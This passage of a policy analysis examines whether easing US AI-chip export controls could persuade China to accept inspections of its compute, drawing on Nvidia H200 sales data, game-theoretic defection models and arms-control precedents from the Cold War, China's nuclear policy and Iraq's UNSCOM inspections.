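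Chinese companies nevertheless ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth over $50 billion, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Forkast. On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The department later approved about ten Chinese buyers, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, still spoke of "very few shipments", according to the South China Morning Post.

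Beijing then eased its restrictions slightly. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each over the following months. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all the licensed chips of the H200's generation. At $27,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 at most.

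Reuters' sources also counted about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price they would be worth $16 billion, almost seven times the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for China. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason.

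### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Beijing may have turned down the H200s because it wants only better chips. Feith suggests that some officials may be holding out for Blackwells, or that Chinese companies already get better chips through smuggling and rental. Nobody has tested this explanation by offering Blackwells. But Chinese chips still cannot match the H200 for training, so a government that cared mainly about computing power would have taken the H200s while pressing for better ones.

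Protection of domestic chipmakers fits the record better. Beijing's reported quota allows foreign chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves inference for Chinese suppliers. Brookings compares this with China's treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, the authorities kept out Visa and Mastercard while a domestic network, UnionPay, improved, and accepted that merchants would have worse service until it did. Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction in China until 2024. In May, Trump gave a similar explanation for the lack of H200 sales, saying that the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips.

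Brookings adds that Beijing expected Washington to cut off the H200 once Chinese companies had come to depend on it, as it had done with the H20. Fear of dependence and a desire to protect Huawei both lead to import limits, so the H200 record doesn't show how much each motive mattered. The difference matters for verification because a promise of lasting access would reduce the fear of dependence but would not protect Huawei's sales.

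Beijing might also be refusing the H200 as a bargaining tactic, to show that it does not need American chips and should be offered more. There is little evidence for this. A government that is bargaining normally says what it wants, and no such demand appears in accounts of the H200 episode. The US trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic at the May summit. Beijing also objected to the November rule, which threatened compute that its companies already rented, far more strongly than it had ever pushed for the H200.

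The companies' orders are therefore a poor guide to R. They asked for more than 2 million H200s, but their government reportedly planned to allow in fewer than 200,000. If Washington offered more H200s in return for inspections, it would be offering chips that Beijing has already refused when no inspections were required.

### How the value changes with time

Denying China chips creates the shortage that makes relief valuable, and that shortage will shrink only if Chinese output rises by more than demand does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 100 units of compute and domestic chips supply 20, leaving a gap of 80 that relief could fill. If domestic supply then triples to 60, the gap falls to 40 if demand stays at 100, but grows to 140 if demand doubles to 200.

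Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded domestic supply in 2026, even though Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion and SMIC planned to increase its advanced output fivefold in two years. The price of Huawei's 950PR rose by about 20 per cent, and buyers were paying three times as much for smuggled H200 servers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the controls, at a total list price of over $35 billion. This suggests that they could not get enough good domestic chips.

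An offer of H200s will lose value to China as Chinese chips improve, even if the shortage gets worse. In City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei says that its Ascend 960 will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with twice the performance, and that new generations will follow in 2028 and 2029. These are promises, and Huawei has yet to show that it can make such chips in quantity. An offer of whatever Nvidia is selling to Americans at the time would hold its value much better, and would gain value if McGuire is right that the gap is widening.

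Whether denial causes this substitution is a separate dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that a ban on sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has tens of billions of dollars in possible sales at stake. Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance long predates the controls, and Amodei argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry in any case. Both say that sales would only help it do so. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports their view that China would pursue self-reliance anyway, since Chinese officials kept protecting domestic chips when Washington offered foreign ones. If they are right, relaxing the controls would not stop R from declining.

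### Machines and memory

Chipmaking equipment may be worth much more to Beijing than finished chips, because China's bottleneck is in manufacturing. Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Cambricon can design AI processors, but SMIC has almost no spare capacity to make them. A shipment of H200s adds to China's compute once and becomes obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine helps add to it every month. The equipment also supports the industry that Beijing is trying to protect and reduces China's exposure to the next American ban. Feith, who wants to stop sales of this equipment to China, calls it perhaps "the most important export-control issue of all" for the same reasons.

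Similar reasoning applies to high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. An AI processor is of little use without it, so if memory runs short, making more processor dies does not produce more finished chips. In that case, imported memory would let China complete chips of its own design, whereas imported H200s would compete with them. It is much less clear how much memory limits Huawei's output today than how much SMIC's capacity limits it.

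Both kinds of relief would be hard for Washington to grant. One stated purpose of the controls is to hold back China's chip industry, and the best machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies whose governments would have to agree. Offering either kind of relief in exchange for verification would also make China's compute harder to verify, because inspectors would need intrusive access to Chinese factories to count the extra chips.

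### Cheaper ways to pay

China has already obtained some relief from US chip controls without admitting any inspectors. Washington allowed H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from them. Its 25 per cent charge on the H200 comes to about $6,750 a chip at the reported price, or $1.35 billion on 200,000 chips, however Nvidia and its customers divide the cost. A large technology company can afford that, and paying it reveals nothing about what happens in a Chinese data centre.

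Beijing can also apply pressure by restricting mineral exports. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a step widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls. It restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff war, and widened those restrictions in October. Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the measures for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and that its export controls helped make Washington back down.

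The clearest effect on chip policy was on the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Feith, who supported the rule, says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The link to the H200 is less clear, because Trump approved the chip's sale to China about five weeks after the truce but officials gave other reasons. Kessler said sales would strengthen the American technology industry, and BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that the White House argued sales would discourage Chinese competitors.

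China's leverage from minerals is limited. It did not prevent the November rule on overseas data centres, which China's Commerce Ministry said broke the leaders' understandings. The ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that new rare-earth controls would end a truce that China also needs. Each time China uses minerals as leverage, it also gives the United States and its allies more reason to find other suppliers.

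Even so, relief gives China a reason to accept inspections only if it could not get that relief in some easier way. In the earlier illustration, relief was worth 10, and China accepted verification when it saw a 60 per cent chance of receiving it. If China could already secure relief worth 4 through fees and mineral pressure, accepting inspections would add only 6. Its expected gain would be 0.6 × 6 + 4 = 7.6, below its cost of 9, and it would refuse. To persuade China to accept, Washington would probably have to offer something that fees and mineral pressure have not yet secured, such as Blackwell chips, advanced chipmaking machines or a lasting right to rent compute abroad.

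## Whether falling behind makes a state accept limits

McGuire's plan works only if a much larger American lead makes Beijing want limits on the American AI programme (the term L in the decision rule) badly enough to accept limits itself. Earlier rivalries offer some evidence on this. The Soviet Union and China both rejected limits when they were furthest behind, and signed some after building enough weapons to feel safer. Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1986 and 1987 don't fit this pattern, because both accepted limits while lagging in important ways.

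### What the side that is behind gains and gives up

A state that is losing a race has good reason to want both sides to stop. If they did, it would no longer have to fear what its rival would do with two more years of progress, and inspectors could warn it if the rival secretly started again.

How much a lagging state gives up by accepting limits depends on the terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of AI compute and China has 20. A freeze would hold China at 20 and end its hope of catching up. An equal ceiling of 100 would let China keep building while the United States stayed at 100, and an equal ceiling of 20 would make the United States scrap four fifths of its compute. China should prefer either ceiling to the freeze, and the United States should prefer the freeze. These offers differ more as the gap in compute widens.

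Leading states have often used arms control to stay ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, lists "advantage" as one of three established aims of such agreements, alongside disarmament and stability. Its examples include the naval agreements between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain held Japan to 60 percent of the naval strength each of them was allowed.

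Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 knowing that the United States could outbuild it without an agreement. It also obtained limits on fortified American and British bases in the western Pacific. The treaty is a precedent for a weaker power accepting limits that kept it behind, but it did not provide for inspectors, and Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave.

### How the gap changes the incentive to defect

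Onni Aarne and James Petrie model the same choice for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They propose security devices on AI chips that could prove to another state how the chips had been used, or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine when two rival blocs would keep an agreement based on such devices.

In the model, each bloc values continued cooperation at 1. Winning an AI race is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both blocs, which happens in a race with probability P(doom). P(W|D) is a bloc's chance of winning if it defects first. Defection pays when

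**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) > 1**

Aarne and Petrie's example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 per cent. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so a bloc defects only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent (1/1.35). They apply the same test to joining an agreement, except that one bloc may already be ahead and so more likely to win. With their values, the two blocs' positions change as follows.

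| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard | Who would join an equal agreement worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | Both |
| 65% | 0.88 | 0.47 | Both |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Only the laggard |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 | Only the laggard |

The laggard's column supports McGuire. If the two sides had even odds of winning, China would refuse any agreement worth less than 0.68 to it, but if the United States had an 80 per cent chance, China would accept anything above 0.27. The leader's column shows a problem with his plan, since the lead that makes China willing also gives the United States a reason to refuse. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join an equal agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent.

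Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader into an agreement. The model allows this, but concessions make the laggard more likely to cheat later. Suppose China accepts terms worth only 0.4 to it, and a secret head start would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent. Cheating is worth 1.35 × 0.35, or 0.47, which is more than 0.4, so China cheats. It would not cheat under an equal agreement worth 1. An agreement that keeps China well behind would therefore need stricter verification than an equal one.

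The model also probably overstates how desperate a lagging state is. It counts defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.3 to China, racing with a 20 per cent chance of winning would be worth 0.49 instead of 0.27, and China would hold out for better terms.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and examines whether each would have time to respond if the other secretly resumed. In this model, the danger comes from the follower. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to absorb as the gap closes. A follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring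 it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A follower short of chips is therefore easier to verify, which is a point in favour of chip denial.

But the pause in Gan's model preserves each country's share of control, so a weaker follower stays behind and has less to lose by breaking it. In the baseline, where a race would leave each country with half the control, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If the leader's share is 55 per cent, cooperation can last only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader is the one tempted to break the agreement, because it makes the two countries equal. Both models use illustrative values, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

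Gan's simulations also suggest that moderate chip denial would delay the follower only slightly. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, increases the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5.

### Why a leader might refuse

Some American analysts argue that the United States should refuse to negotiate limits on AI with China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. They expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law, and they want Washington to deny it as many inputs as possible instead.

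The two authors offer little direct evidence about what China would do under an AI agreement. Their argument still matters politically because it treats Chinese interest in limits as a reason to reject them. If a wider lead did make Beijing willing to negotiate, people who reason this way would conclude that denying it chips was working and should continue.

Fear of falling behind may also be hard to see from outside. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that governments avoid looking eager for arms control because adversaries may then demand concessions on other disputes. A frightened Chinese government might therefore act indifferent, so its present coolness toward limits is weak evidence of how it would respond to a two-year gap. Weisiger also argues that leaders rarely bargain seriously until a shock such as the Cuban Missile Crisis shows them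 that failure could be catastrophic.

### Soviet choices from 1946 to 1972

The nuclear gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was widest when only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June 1946, during that period, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working, and no state would be able to veto punishment for a violation.

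The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first. It abstained when the UN commission approved the American plan in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In 1946, fear of a stronger rival led Moscow to build faster rather than accept inspectors. The terms of the Baruch Plan help explain this, since they would have opened Soviet industry to foreigners and halted the Soviet programme while American bombs still existed. Moscow also expected to have its own bomb soon. China is similar in that respect, because it has a large chip programme under way and, by McGuire's own account, expects to catch up.

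In January 1964 President Johnson made Moscow another unequal offer, a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles, bombers and defences. The United States then had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Moscow declined and kept building.

Talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, so neither side was clearly accepting an inferior position.

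Between 1964 and 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union reached parity. Both also acquired satellites that could count missile silos, so they could check the 1972 limits without admitting inspectors. The agreement is therefore evidence linking parity to limits, but not evidence about whether parity makes states accept intrusive verification.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day, is better evidence for McGuire's argument. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin had rejected Johnson's case for limiting missile defences. By 1972 the United States was building a more advanced system than the one around Moscow, and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit of two sites with 100 interceptors each. Fear of American technology probably contributed. But the Soviet Union had enough offensive missiles to protect itself if the treaty failed. It lagged in one technology but was roughly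 equal overall, so accepting limits was much safer for it than it would be for China in the position McGuire wants.

### Why Moscow admitted inspectors in 1986 and 1987

For four decades Soviet governments treated most on-site inspection as spying. That changed in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 states agreed on rules for military exercises in Europe. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection at short notice, and the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year.

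The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and went much further on inspection. For 13 years, each side could visit the other's missile bases at short notice and keep inspectors stationed outside one missile plant. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

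The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give an economic explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the country had a very heavy defence burden. Western companies were spreading research and production across borders, especially in advanced industries, but the Soviet Union took no part in this. Staying in the rivalry meant falling further behind each year. On their account, Gorbachev's new ideas were largely a response to these pressures, and many officials who did not share his liberal outlook also came to think the old policy was unaffordable.

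If technological isolation pushed the Soviet Union to open up, it can eventually do the same to other proud and secretive states. Robert English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) disputes that premise. It traces Gorbachev's thinking to a circle of reformers that had been forming since the 1950s, and argues that economic decline left Soviet leaders with several options, including a harder line. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasises the role of scientists who worked across the two blocs. In 1986, for example, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project gave Soviet officials some experience of foreign monitoring before they accepted it in a treaty.

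The timing supports English and Evangelista, particularly on inspection. The Soviet economy was already in trouble under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, but none of them accepted inspections like those agreed in Stockholm, and in November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and accepted the Stockholm inspections within 18 months, though the technological gap had hardly changed. According to Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, the General Staff opposed the inspections and Gorbachev overruled it. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had also shown Gorbachev the harm secrecy could do.

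Isolation still explains well why Moscow wanted a way out of the rivalry, but not as well why it chose the way and the time that it did. A policy of widening the gap with China and waiting for a leader like Gorbachev could therefore take decades or fail altogether.

It is harder to tell how much Western technology controls contributed. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and Washington tightened its policy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Because of the controls, the Soviet Union waited longer and paid more for advanced computers and machine tools. But under central planning, Soviet industry made poor use even of the technology it already had, and smuggling weakened the controls. In the early 1980s, for instance, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied equipment that helped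 the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

Neither the Stockholm agreement nor the missile treaty lifted CoCom's export controls in return for inspections. CoCom's members made their major cuts to the control list only in 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. Technology denial may have added to the burden of a long rivalry, but this episode is not a precedent for easing controls in exchange for inspections. The Soviet Union of the 1980s was also isolated across most of its economy, whereas China trades with almost every country and is short of a narrow group of products.

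Soviet policy towards Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, comes closest to the situation McGuire describes. Soviet leaders feared that they could not match the technology, and this made them willing to accept limits on their own weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine the programme to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused to trade away the American advantage.

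In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to missile defence, and the two sides then finished the treaty. He accepted inspections covering a class of missiles in which the Soviet Union outnumbered the United States, but never obtained the limits he wanted on missile defence, where it was behind.

### China's refusals and the test-ban treaty

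China's own conduct in nuclear arms control is more relevant to a forecast about Beijing. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. The American arsenal is about eight times as large as China's, and Beijing gives this difference as its main reason for staying out of talks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports that on 16 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman called Chinese participation at this stage unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

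China sets out its position more fully in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It holds that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive reductions". Nuclear transparency should, in its view, be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and for now it considers openness about intentions and policies most useful. This comes close to rejecting inspection by a stronger rival. A state with few weapons also has more to fear from anyone who learns where they are.

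These reasons are convenient for a country expanding its nuclear forces. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes reports of a build-up unmatched in scale by any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kurdistan24's *Trump Says Xi Responded 'Very Positively' to Potential U.S.-China-Russia Nuclear Deal* cites a Pentagon estimate that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that China's government has explained little of this build-up.

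Like China, Britain and France have been reluctant to join wider arms-control talks, mainly because their arsenals are smaller, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Neither of these American allies plans to overtake the United States, which suggests that having fewer weapons itself makes states wary of limits.

The terms of a limit could also affect whether a state that is behind accepts it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. A shared ceiling at that level would constrain China little and would not hold it to a smaller force than the other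 two countries. But the ceiling would be unstable without formal verification, and New START had allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). China has not accepted comparable inspections of its nuclear forces.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without mentioning limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up. By the January estimates, that would still leave the United States with almost five times as many warheads as China.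 If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing may settle for much less than parity, and it is showing this flexibility while its arsenal is growing.

China has also signed a treaty that kept it at a disadvantage. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban preserved a large American advantage in test data. China had reacted very differently in 1963, when it had no bomb and denounced the first, partial test ban as a fraud. It tested its first bomb the following year.

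When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had a working deterrent and had just finished a last series of tests, so it could stop testing without leaving itself defenceless. The treaty also set the same rule for every member. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that narrow military interest cannot fully explain why China signed, and that China cared about its image among the many states that wanted the ban. All of these reasons could apply even if the American lead had not grown.

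The nuclear test ban treaty required less of China than most forms of compute verification would. It relies mainly on a worldwide network of sensors, and an on-site inspection requires votes from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, a threshold China helped raise. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and because it has never entered into force, no country can demand an inspection. American officials now allege that China has resumed testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the two governments have discussed the allegation quietly this year.

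A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may be enough to deter a rival with thousands, so a nuclear power can stop building while it is behind and still feel safe. It is much less clear that any amount of compute would protect China in the same way against a more capable American AI programme. If Chinese leaders believe that some amount would, they are more likely to accept limits after reaching it than while chip denial keeps them below it. If they believe they would be safe only if they were ahead, they may badly want the United States to limit its own programme, but Washington would be as reluctant to do so as Reagan was to limit missile defence at Reykjavik.

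## What inspectors would learn, and why denial makes it costlier to show

China could want limits on American AI and still refuse inspectors, because inspectors would learn more than whether China was keeping an agreement. The harm from this is the disclosure cost (I) in the decision rule. Inspected states have always suffered some such harm, but chip denial gives China more to hide and gives Washington an immediate use for whatever inspectors find.

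### When inspection is both sufficient and safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a bargain between two states. State B can arm in secret. State A can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, all of which are costly. Both would do better if B agreed not to arm and A rewarded it for complying.

B chooses whether to let A monitor it. If B refuses, A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Monitoring makes A more likely to catch a violation, but A may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. The model applies fairly directly to export controls because A's possible responses include sanctions.

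A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter B from cheating, and it must not reveal so much that A would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Leaving out the discount on future gains, B is deterred if

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and A can use that saving to reward B. G is what B gains by arming successfully rather than being caught, and k is B's cost of making the attempt.

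Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so A must detect at least 62.5 per cent of attempts. If spies and satellites catch only 30 per cent, there can be no deal unless B admits inspectors.

Now suppose that everything in dispute is worth 100, and that a conflict would leave A with 60 and B with 30. B can always shut the inspectors out and start arming, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of 70 and an 80 per cent chance of 30. After subtracting the 1 that arming uses up, this option is worth 37 on average. B will therefore reject any deal that gives it less than 37, which leaves at most 63 for A. A deal is still possible if inspections raise what A can expect from a conflict from 60 to 62, but not if they raise it to 65, because A would then expect more from a conflict than from any deal B would accept.

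When no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, the two states keep arming even though both lose by it. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could offer more access. The main obstacle in their model is therefore the other information that inspectors would learn.

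### Weak cupboards and missile factories

Evidence from the years between the world wars suggests that states hide weakness as carefully as strength. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check compliance.

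The talks on intermediate-range missiles show that the harm a state expects from disclosure can fall. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and Moscow refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round they proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without recording the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders meanwhile came to think that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The 1987 treaty had political causes, but Gorbachev was also accepting inspections that would reveal less than those his predecessors had refused.

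Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement in very different settings, but they don't show how often it does. Their third case, Iraq, is the closest to US chip denial because economic restrictions were already in place when the inspectors arrived.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, created an inspection body, UNSCOM, and gave the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also provided that the ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met these demands.

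Iraq cheated from the start by declaring only part of its weapons programmes. It secretly destroyed much of the rest in the summer of 1991, so it could not later prove what it had got rid of. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found documents on its nuclear programme. The inspectors still supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and installed cameras at industrial sites. They learned much more after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq handed over a large collection of papers.

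Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors because they were now investigating how it had hidden the programmes. The Special Security Organisation, which had concealed the weapons, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them would learn where he slept and who protected him. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

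They had good reason to worry. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with the plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications.

Meanwhile, American officials indicated that compliance would not end the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want them lifted while Saddam was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and that November President Clinton said they would last as long as Saddam did. Iraq had more to lose from disclosure because Saddam could see from these statements that the state receiving the inspectors' information still wanted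 him gone. Whether China would expect restrictions to outlast its compliance is a separate question about p, the chance that relief arrives and lasts.

In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan persuaded Iraq to open eight presidential sites to inspectors accompanied by diplomats. But Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August and ended its remaining cooperation on 31 October, the day Clinton signed a law that made Saddam's removal American policy. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The targets included the organisations that protected Saddam, and the journalist William Arkin argued in the Washington Post that planners had relied on intelligence from the inspections to choose them.

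Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons. If China refused to open a chip factory, some officials in Washington would probably take that as evidence that it had undeclared chips, whatever its real reason.

Another explanation for Saddam's behaviour is that he was bluffing to deter Iran. He told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how America would react to his keeping inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman reject the bluffing explanation, but even if it is right, he was hiding weakness from an enemy, which is also a disclosure cost.

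Iraq was a defeated country whose leader feared being killed. China has nuclear weapons and could expel inspectors without expecting an invasion, so its leaders have much less to fear from letting them in. But in both cases, what inspectors learned would help the inspecting power in a continuing campaign against the country. The aim in Iraq was regime change, and in China it is to hold back the chip industry.

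### Why chips are hard to inspect narrowly

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspectors can examine some technologies without seeing much else. It depends on how easily they can tell military from civilian use and on how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more secrets by accident when the technology is widely used.

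A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check, but they learn little there about other weapons such as tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because it gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

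Both problems arose with satellites during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies, navies and businesses had all come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban could reveal too much about American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies and found five that had both problems. States had reached an arms-control agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

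They expect AI to be equally hard to control. Their forecast is weaker evidence about AI chips, because their data cover whole weapons, not components such as microprocessors. They also assume inspectors would need to read an AI system's code, whereas most compute verification begins by counting hardware.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a less discouraging view of compute itself. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, so it is easier to find than a biological weapon. But the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. While checking the size of a run, a monitor could also learn how quickly China can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities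 do national-security work.

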